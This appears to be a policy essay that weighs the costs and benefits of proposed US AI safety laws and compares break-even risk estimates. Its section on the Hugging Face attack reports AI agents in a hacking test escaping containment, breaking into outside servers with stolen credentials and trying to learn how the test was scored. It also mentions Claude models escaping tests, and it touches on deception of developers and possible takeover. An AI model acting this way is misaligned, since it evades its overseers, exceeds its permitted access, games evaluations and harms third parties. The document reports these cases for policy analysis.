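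Planners use robust decision making for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well across them, so they don't need a single probability. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method largely untested for frontier AI, but a simple version is easy to try. The table compares two hypothetical laws aimed at a disaster that would kill a million people. The cheap one costs $50 million a year and removes 5 percent of the risk, and the strict one costs $5 billion a year and removes 25 percent.

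| Yearly risk of the disaster | No law | Cheap law, net benefit a year | Strict law, net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | –$49 million | –$5.0 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | +$21 million | –$4.6 billion |
| 1 in 500 | 0 | +$1.4 billion | +$2.1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | +$7.1 billion | +$30.5 billion |

A common rule is to measure how far each option falls short of the best choice in each possible future, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the analyst considers only the two lowest risks, the result is no law. Adding a risk of 1 in 500 changes the result to the cheap law, and also adding 1 in 100 changes it to the strict one. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how likely each row is, but still has to decide which rows to include. A person who finds a yearly risk of 1 in 100 absurd will leave it out, so people who disagree about probability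 will also disagree about what belongs in the table.

### Invented disasters and insurance premiums

Two proposals from December 2025 aim to produce better estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a full list of what could go wrong, and that people tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst possible. It suggests that an agency write detailed stories of AI disasters and have insurance underwriters estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. The agency would publish the results and then write another story.

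This approach is modeled on a US Treasury program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. In the researchers' own AI example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system closes. The people who write the scenarios don't set the probabilities, so underwriters can conclude that a frightening scenario is close to impossible. Carpenter and colleagues hope this will temper both complacency and overreaction. Carpenter acknowledges support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which may matter to critics who distrust the funding of AI safety research.

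In the Treasury exercise's Atlanta scenario, insurers estimate their losses but not the chance of the attack, which is the harder half of the task. The researchers concede that estimates of disasters that never happen can't be checked against actual outcomes. Their mathematical model treats the underwriters' errors about losses as random, so the errors average out, but more rounds won't remove a bias that the underwriters share. The exact attack in a scenario will also almost certainly never happen, so an estimate is useful only if it covers a whole class of similar attacks.

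In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes making insurers bear some of the risk. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the paper. An insurer that covers an AI developer has a reason to inspect the developer, demand precautions and charge more for carelessness, and it can adjust the price as knowledge improves. Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to form by itself, so he favors a law requiring a few major developers to buy cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would buy it from one specialized insurer owned by its customers. No developer could rely solely on an insurer that it alone owns.

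A premium is a better estimate than an opinion because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. But an insurer can undercharge for very rare disasters for decades and still look successful. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses, in a law that led to the Treasury program behind the Atlanta scenario. If private insurers wouldn't price terrorism without public help, they are unlikely to reliably price an AI disaster that kills a million people.

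### The costs that supporters leave out

Critics also say that supporters count the lawyers and auditors but ignore the larger costs of a safety law.

The possible loss of open models was the most contested of these costs in 2024. SB 1047 extended the original developer's duty of care to cheaply modified copies of its model, so companies might have stopped publishing their models' weights.

That loss is as hard to estimate as the risk. In 2024 the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, but that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own. Open AI models are a different product, and nobody can say how many of them SB 1047 would have kept off the market, so the largest cost the critics cite is also a guess.

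Delaying new models could cost more than complying with the law. Suppose each year's progress in AI adds half a percent to US output, or about $155 billion. A law that delayed every new model by one day would then cost about $425 million a year, more than eight times the $50 million allowed earlier for compliance. A twelve-day delay would cost about $5 billion. The public rarely notices such losses, because nobody can identify who would have benefited. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that a 1962 law requiring proof that new drugs worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists dispute how much of the decline the law caused.

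Whether an AI law delays a model's release depends on the law's terms. A company can write the documents that SB 53 requires while it is still testing a model. SB 1047's release standard could have held a model back for months if lawyers and engineers had disagreed about what counted as unreasonable risk.

Three writers on AI law, Dean Ball, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, complained mainly about legal uncertainty and conflicting state rules. Frazier objected to an early version of New York's RAISE Act because terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were unclear, the attorney general might enforce the law badly, and there might not be enough qualified auditors. He also thought the penalties could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Ball and Rozenshtein worried that one state would in effect set the balance between risk and progress for the whole country.

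State rules now differ. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and Illinois has passed the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A company can still obey all three states' rules by following the strictest one on each point, because none of these provisions forbids what another state requires. Ball and Rozenshtein's worry has more substance, because a developer that follows the strictest rules everywhere lets the strictest state decide how it operates in the others.

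### Ball's case and the reply from the Institute for Law and AI

Ball objected to SB 1047 partly because it contained too much to assess. Writing in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he called it a sweeping bill that "was simply biting off more than it could chew". Besides the liability rules, it would have created an auditing industry with its own regulator and required data centers to check who their customers were. He thought only the liability rules had received much public debate. If he was right, supporters could hardly have known the bill's total cost. He proposed splitting it up and considering audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements separately.

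In the same essay, Ball wrote that nobody should assume the arrival of advanced AI will "go well" by default, but he doubted that this bill was a sensible response. That judgement is more about the bill's effects and costs than about the probability of catastrophe.

The law professor Peter Salib (2025) replied to critics like Ball in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI. He was puzzled that people who agree AI could kill thousands or millions keep opposing the laws aimed at that danger. He accepted that many of their criticisms were true but thought they would apply to "literally any law", since every statute has vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and compliance costs always fall harder on small companies. He argued that the two bills were good by the critics' own standards because they applied only to companies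 spending more than $100 million on training, let those companies choose their precautions, and barred private lawsuits.

Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general and thinks the average AI bill is "horrible". He used this as an argument for the RAISE Act, because a law Congress wrote from scratch would probably be worse. He also expected no federal safety law soon. The critics wanted Congress to ban state AI laws in the meantime, which he said would leave the country with no rules on AI catastrophe at all. One state law can't conflict with others that don't exist yet, and if states did pass a messy collection of laws, Congress could still override them.

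Events since June 2025 support parts of both arguments. The Senate removed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and Congress was still debating safety bills in September 2026, as Salib expected. But California's experience is evidence against the idea that rejecting a flawed bill leaves only something worse or nothing. SB 53 covers transparency and whistleblower protection, two of the three pieces Ball suggested considering separately. Ball later sat on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

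Salib's argument also works only for people who share his concern about AI risk. He tells readers to accept the RAISE Act if they "care about catastrophic risk from AI" and calls having no law a very bad outcome. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to agree. A flawed law is better than none only if its benefits exceed its costs, so that person would still have to estimate both from uncertain inputs.

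### What the Hugging Face attack changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, KTVU reported, and nobody had told them to leave the test. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards because it expected the environment to contain the agents. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Its reporter described the aim as essentially stealing the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

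Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and broken into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

These attacks make it hard to call every harm in the bills hypothetical. In 2024, an attack by an AI system on another company without instructions was still a forecast. The Carnegie report now calls risks of this kind "serious, documented concerns". The attacks also weaken Ng's case for regulating applications. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, with no customer or product, so rules on the use of AI in hospitals or cars would not have prevented the break-in.

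The mass harms in the bills remain hypothetical. There are no reports that the Hugging Face attack killed or injured anyone, and its damage appears to have been far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. A sceptic can reasonably say that the attack showed a company failing to contain its own software, and that better containment is cheaper than a law. Scott Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot".

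California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
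- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The OpenAI agents' unsupervised cyberattack was the kind of conduct that counts toward catastrophic risk, but the harm was too small for the second category, and the third didn't apply because no one was injured. The Hindustan Times gives a different reason, that the attack happened in an "evaluation phase" designed to elicit bad behavior, which matches the exception in the fourth category. But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and it isn't clear that a hacking test is designed to provoke deception of the developer, so Snow's explanation fits the text better.

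The gap came from a choice the legislature made. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California had weakened the duty to report hacking unless it caused physical harm, while New York's bill covered potential harm. SB 1047's reporting rule, which included some cases of a model acting on its own, would arguably have covered the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

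This matters for the cost-benefit case because SB 53's main purpose is to produce better evidence. The Carnegie report describes a dilemma in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. Yet the public learned the details of the year's most informative incident because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish them. Aviation regulators, by contrast, learn a great deal from near misses, which pilots and air traffic controllers have reported confidentially to NASA since 1976.

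Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* had praised SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". But the law's incident reporting rules covered disasters that had never occurred, and the first serious attack fell outside them.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, now wants SB 53 to cover such cases. Engadget reported that the company asked for a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That amendment would set a much lower threshold than $1 billion in damage.

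#### From small incidents to large ones

Insurers and engineers often use small accidents to estimate the rate of large ones, but four break-ins are too few for this. Suppose AI agents break into four organizations a year, and each break-in costs an illustrative $10 million. An attack costing at least $10 billion would happen about once in 250 years if losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, but about once in eight years if losses a hundred times as large are only ten times as rare.

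On the earlier figures, a $50 million law that removed a tenth of the risk would pay for itself if a $10 billion attack came more often than once in 20 years. Four incidents can't show which pattern is right, so they are consistent with the law easily paying for itself or falling far short. The attacks also happened in tests, some with reduced safeguards. Companies will presumably contain their models better in future, but the models are also becoming more capable.

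### The biology trial

The best experimental evidence on biological weapons gives sceptics more support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2 percent) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The researchers found no significant benefit from AI.

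The trial could have missed a fairly large effect because so few people in either group finished, so it doesn't show that AI is useless to a novice. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 (a factor below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate).

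That range allows a crude break-even calculation. In the earlier example, the $50 million law broke even if AI added at least one COVID-sized pandemic every 32,000 years on average. Suppose AI changes the rate of deliberate pandemics by the same factor as it changed success in the laboratory. With a factor of 1.4, the law breaks even if such pandemics would otherwise happen at least once in about 13,000 years. With a factor of 2.62, once in 52,000 years is enough. With a factor of 0.74, AI lowers the risk and the law can't be justified on this ground.

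The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. Carpenter and colleagues mention an older RAND exercise in which researchers playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and AI made little difference to their plans. Both results are reasons to lower a risk estimate based only on AI models' high scores in biology exams, but they provide little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a newer model.

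### The same estimate can justify opposite votes

Because the inputs are so uncertain, two people with the same low estimate of catastrophe can reasonably disagree about a bill. Suppose both put the yearly risk of an AI-assisted disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 50,000, an expected loss of $284 million a year. One thinks that published safety plans and protected whistleblowers would remove a fifth of the risk, which is worth $57 million a year, and supports a law costing $50 million. The other opposes the law because they think companies would mostly write down what they already do, removing a fiftieth of the risk, which is worth less than $6 million a year.

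The opponent can object to the law without thinking that the supporter is a doomer, and may point to OpenAI's unreported attack as a sign that the law does less than its drafters hoped. The supporter can answer that the attack shows why the reporting rule should be wider. The opponent might also believe that the law would delay new models by a day, and that the harm from this delay would outweigh even the benefit the supporter estimates.

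People may also disagree about what to do when nobody knows the costs and risks. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government that wants to restrict people, while aviation rules put it on the company that wants to fly a new airliner. Which rule a person prefers for AI depends partly on whether they think a frontier model is more like a published book or an aircraft, and a more accurate p(doom) wouldn't settle that.

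## Which measures depend on a high estimate of catastrophe

Someone's estimate of catastrophe may be high enough to justify a light safety requirement but far too low to justify a heavy one. An AI company can publish a safety plan with some staff time and a few lawyers, whereas a ban on the most capable systems would give up whatever those systems might have produced. In 2026, members of Congress and the head of one AI company proposed measures across almost the whole range between these two.

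The table applies the break-even formula to five measures, starting with the cheapest, for three harms: a cyberattack that does $300 billion in damage, a disaster that kills a million people, and the death of everyone in the United States. The cost of each measure and the share of risk it removes are rough assumptions, and the share is larger for stricter measures.

| Measure | Assumed cost a year | Assumed share of risk removed | Break-even yearly risk of a $300 billion cyberattack | Break-even yearly risk of a million deaths | Break-even yearly risk of the death of all Americans |
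|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | $50 million | 2 percent | 1 in 120 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Outside audits | $300 million | 5 percent | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 780,000 |
| Power to block a model | $1.3 billion | 10 percent | 1 in 23 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 360,000 |
| Speed limit on AI that builds AI | $88 billion | 20 percent | None | 1 in 32 | 1 in 11,000 |
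| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause | $850 billion | 50 percent | None | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2,800 |

"None" again means that even a certain harm would not justify the cost.

Justifying a speed limit takes a much higher estimate of risk than justifying the power to block a model. A person who puts the chance of a million-death AI disaster at 2 percent over a century can support disclosure, and at 9 percent the same reasoning supports a blocking power. A speed limit would be justified only if a disaster of that size happened about every 32 years, and a ban only if one happened every 8. Supporters of these two measures therefore have to count extinction, or something close to it, among the possible harms.

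Once they do, the probability of extinction needed to justify either measure falls steeply, to about 0.9 percent over a century for the speed limit and 3.5 percent for the ban. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a probability too low to justify either, while the median AI expert's estimate was high enough for the speed limit and just high enough for the ban. Both thresholds are well below the 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in the 2024 survey, though that survey set no deadline.

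### Disclosure and incident reports

The main federal proposal, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's July bill, builds on SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53 and uses the same thresholds of deaths and damage. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. That would include a heavily funded company that had barely started selling anything, which SB 53's revenue test would exclude.

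The bill's reporting rule is also wider than California's. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The wider rule would add little cost, because a company that loses control of a model has to investigate anyway. If the rule raised the share of risk removed from 2 to 4 percent, the break-even risks in the table's first row would halve.

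Rep. Jay Obernolte's stated reasons for the bill don't involve extinction. In his office's announcement, he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the country ahead in AI. Trahan said Americans deserved confidence that companies were developing the most powerful models responsibly. The announcement also presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, a reason that appeals to the industry.

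The case for some policies doesn't depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, uses the economist's term "low-regret" for measures that are worth taking even if the forecasts behind them turn out to be wrong. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes some measures of this kind: screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and securing the software the internet runs on. These would help against natural epidemics and human hackers, but they put no duties on AI developers.

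### Outside audits

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. Every year, a large developer would hire an auditor to confirm that it was following its own safety framework, and neither firm could have a financial interest in the other. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and that a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

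The $300 million in the table is what 15 developers would spend in a year if each spent $20 million on auditors and on the staff who deal with them. The total is probably too high, since few companies would reach the upper tier.

Under the bill, verifiers would apply something close to the break-even test. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Legislators can vote for this standard without believing in doom, but applying it requires choosing a probability. A verifier who thinks extinction is nearly impossible will approve a model that a more worried verifier would reject. The bill would revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned the developer and been ignored. This penalty gives verifiers a reason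 to be careful, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, supports the bill because it relies on specialists outside government and has the Commerce Department intervene only in an emergency. Critics who are more worried doubt that anyone can do the verifiers' job. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised this objection to all case-by-case approval of models, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026). They argued that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, audits remove less of the risk than the 5 percent in the table. If audits remove 1 percent, the break-even risk of a million-death disaster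 rises to about 1 in 470.

Dario Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, as is sometimes done with bank supervisors. Six researchers from METR have worked at Anthropic on these terms since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Six salaries are a trivial expense for a company of that size, so someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could support this measure too.

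### A power to block or shut down a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

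Like liability, this power costs little unless the government uses it. If a year's progress in AI is worth $155 billion, as assumed earlier, a 90-day ban on the newest models of a developer with a third of the market would cost up to about $13 billion. One mistaken order every ten years would cost an average of about $1.3 billion a year. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because customers could switch to a rival or an older model.

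These figures suggest that blocking a model makes little sense at the bill's threshold. An order costing $13 billion isn't worth issuing to prevent $1 billion in damage, even if the damage is certain, but it is worth issuing to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. The Secretary could also choose a much cheaper restriction than a full suspension, such as making a developer cut off a model's access to hacking tools.

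Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers of advanced systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down, including by cutting off users, WLRN reported. The sponsors' announcement referred to systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". The duty resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which was dropped from SB 53. A company that runs its models on its own computers can already switch them off, so it would pay mainly for planning and drills. But a company can't recall weights it has published, so the cost to developers of open models would depend on whether the law covered copies outside their control.

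Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to do so, and no other agency could suspend a model's development or internal use. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, Mother Jones reported. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the process to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards and said courts should guard against abuse of such a large power. He said the draft took its damage thresholds directly from California law.

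Zvi Mowshowitz, who favors stronger limits, published Cimino's statement with his own objections. Mowshowitz wrote that workplace and chemical hazards are "ordinary amounts of danger", for which regulators can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down before arguing about it.

Their disagreement depends partly on how bad the worst case is. Holding back one developer's newest models for two weeks while a court considers the evidence would cost about $2 billion. That is worthwhile if it removes a 1 in 7,000 chance of a million deaths, or a 1 in 2.4 million chance of everyone in the country dying. Someone considering only billion-dollar accidents should therefore want the hearing first, but anyone who takes extinction even slightly seriously should want the models held back during the hearing.

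### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. In recursive self-improvement, each generation helps produce a better one, so progress speeds up. In its full form, an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive published on November 30, asks for legislation that would prevent this.

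Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five parts of Amodei's outline. Companies would assess risks when they began training a frontier model, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed firms would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend that period. Finally, regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match. Amodei did not propose specific levels.

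The cost of the waiting period depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that lost all of that help for 60 to 90 days would fall behind by at most 30 to 45 days, and by less in practice because it could keep using older models. With one wait a year, the delays add up, and the cost averages about $88 billion a year over ten years, the figure in the table.

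Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident.

Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't rest on a high p(doom). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $300 billion attack can't justify the speed limit over a decade. But in the first year the limit would cost about $16 billion, and it would pay for itself if the chance of such an attack were above about 27 percent. Amodei didn't say how likely he thought such an attack was.

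In his November essay, he puts more weight on good decisions, saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the formula, this is a claim about the share of risk removed. If careful work during a two-month wait could remove half of the danger instead of a fifth, the break-even risk of extinction would fall to about 1 in 27,000 a year. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. People with higher estimates of danger may reject the speed limit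 because they think it would do too little.

A delay can also increase risk. Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its computing power separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using a model of a given strength. Slower research gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure at each level of ability. In Gan's main scenarios, early safety work reduces customers' services by 11.5 percent during the period of rapid progress and cuts the underlying hazard by almost half. If the same proportion held for a sceptic's 1 percent estimate, the risk would fall to about 0.5 percent, but the result depends on assumptions about how productive safety research is.

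Some supporters of pacing are not mainly worried about catastrophe. The summary of Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, gives the argument as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If careful development avoids accidents and shutdowns that would delay the industry later, pacing costs less than $88 billion a year and may save money. OpenAI's training pauses after its agents' attacks are some evidence that accidents cause delays, though nobody knows how those delays compare with a compulsory wait every year.

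Other pacing proposals assume much higher risks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than a 1 percent existential risk per month, or about 11 percent a year. Almost no sceptic believes a company could be that dangerous, so a regulator who agreed with Yann LeCun, for example, would find every company in compliance.

### A ban on superintelligence

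Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on September 23. Besides the permanent ban, it would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*) and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The sponsors' reasons come closer to invoking extinction than those given for any of the other measures. Casar said the country had to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and Sanders compared the present course to driving toward a cliff.

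The $850 billion in the table is the average yearly cost of a ten-year halt in AI progress, assuming each lost year would have added half a percent to US output. A short pause would cost much less. The permanent ban might also leave room for useful progress, depending on how regulators apply its definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". But the cost would be higher if AI progress is worth more than half a percent a year.

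Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, the ban would cost a further $4.3 trillion a year at the government's value of a statistical life. It would then break even at a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 460, or roughly 20 percent over a century, which is a doomer's estimate by most definitions. People who doubt that AI is so powerful have less reason to expect the cures, but also less reason to fear extinction. The cures would add much less to the cost of a speed limit, which would only delay them.

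The share of risk that a US ban would remove is especially uncertain. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If a US ban removed 10 percent of the risk instead of 50, the break-even extinction risk in the table would rise from 1 in 2,800 a year to about 1 in 550, or 17 percent over a century. A ban that other countries joined would remove more of the risk, but a bill in Congress can't guarantee that they would join.

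According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Someone with that estimate would accept almost any sacrifice to prevent a takeover. A person could also favor a ban to protect jobs or limit the power of AI companies. The lost output would then matter less to them, and a lower probability of catastrophe would be enough to justify the ban.

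Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by the end of November 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House was about to leave for the midterm elections. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority may improve the chances of a law, but President Trump could veto it.

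### Whether a mild law leads to a harsh one

If a disclosure law makes a ban more likely, it costs more than $50 million a year. Scott Aaronson described but rejected the view that SB 1047 was a "stalking horse" for people worried about AI catastrophes, who would "take a mile rather than an inch".

Aaronson's reply that this objection would count against any regulation of AI is a little too broad. He thought anyone who relied on it must either deny that building humanlike intelligence is risky or oppose all government intervention in markets. But a law on deepfakes or biased hiring software gives no special standing to people who fear extinction, so a critic could accept such laws and still worry that a law framed around catastrophe would grow.

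Small probabilities make a large difference to this objection. If a disclosure law raised the chance of an unjustified ban by 1 in 1,000, the law's expected cost would rise by $850 million a year, 17 times its direct cost. But a mild law could also make a ban less likely by preventing a disaster that would lead voters to demand one. The objection therefore depends on evidence that mild AI laws lead to harsher ones.

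California's record at first suggests the opposite, because SB 53 required much less than SB 1047 would have. Demands became stronger again in 2026, but nearly all of them had been made before SB 53.

| Demand in 2026 | Earlier version | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a model acting on its own, even without injury | Some cases in SB 1047 (2024) | Only for some deception of the developer |
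| Outside audits | SB 1047 | No |
| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 | No |
| Power to keep a dangerous model off the market | Amodei's Senate testimony (2023); SB 1047 | No |
| Limits on AI that builds AI | *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) | No |
| Pause in advanced development | Future of Life Institute's open letter (2023) | No |

More than half a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Amodei (2023) asked a Senate subcommittee to require that new models pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) already defined frontier models by the 10^26 threshold and covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treated the automation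 of AI research as a real possibility. SB 53, the mild law, can't have created these demands, because people were already making them.

It could still have helped them succeed, and the state laws clearly influenced the federal bills. The federal drafters copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and seem to have borrowed from Illinois too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed in June that the draft from Obernolte and Trahan built on the audit requirement in Illinois SB 315 and greatly expanded it. That draft appeared before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain its audit requirement.

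The federal bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. The new under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt more companies, but couldn't lower them. The critics' worry applies better to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the under secretary would review every year and could tighten without another vote in Congress.

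Amodei's positions changed quickly. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier 2026) reports that in January 2026 he was asking for "surgical" intervention and pointing to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a testing system like the aviation regulator's, with the power to block models. By November he wanted a speed limit. A critic could cite this as a very clear case of someone demanding much more after getting a little.

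But Amodei attributed his September proposals to the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Cimino said that after the summer's incidents Anthropic changed its draft to let a court halt a company's internal use of a model and to require reports when a model breaks out of containment. Mowshowitz, who already wanted a power over internal use, wrote that it would once have been a "complete non-starter" and that the Hugging Face attack had opened it to discussion.

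Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic wants the harsher measures. He pointed out on November 30 that the only federal bill the company had promoted was its October draft, which had none of the strong provisions in Amodei's essay. The draft would have overridden some state laws, whereas the essay asks for federal rules that states can exceed. If Bullock is right, Anthropic, the best-known example of escalating demands, has so far asked for more in essays than in its lobbying.
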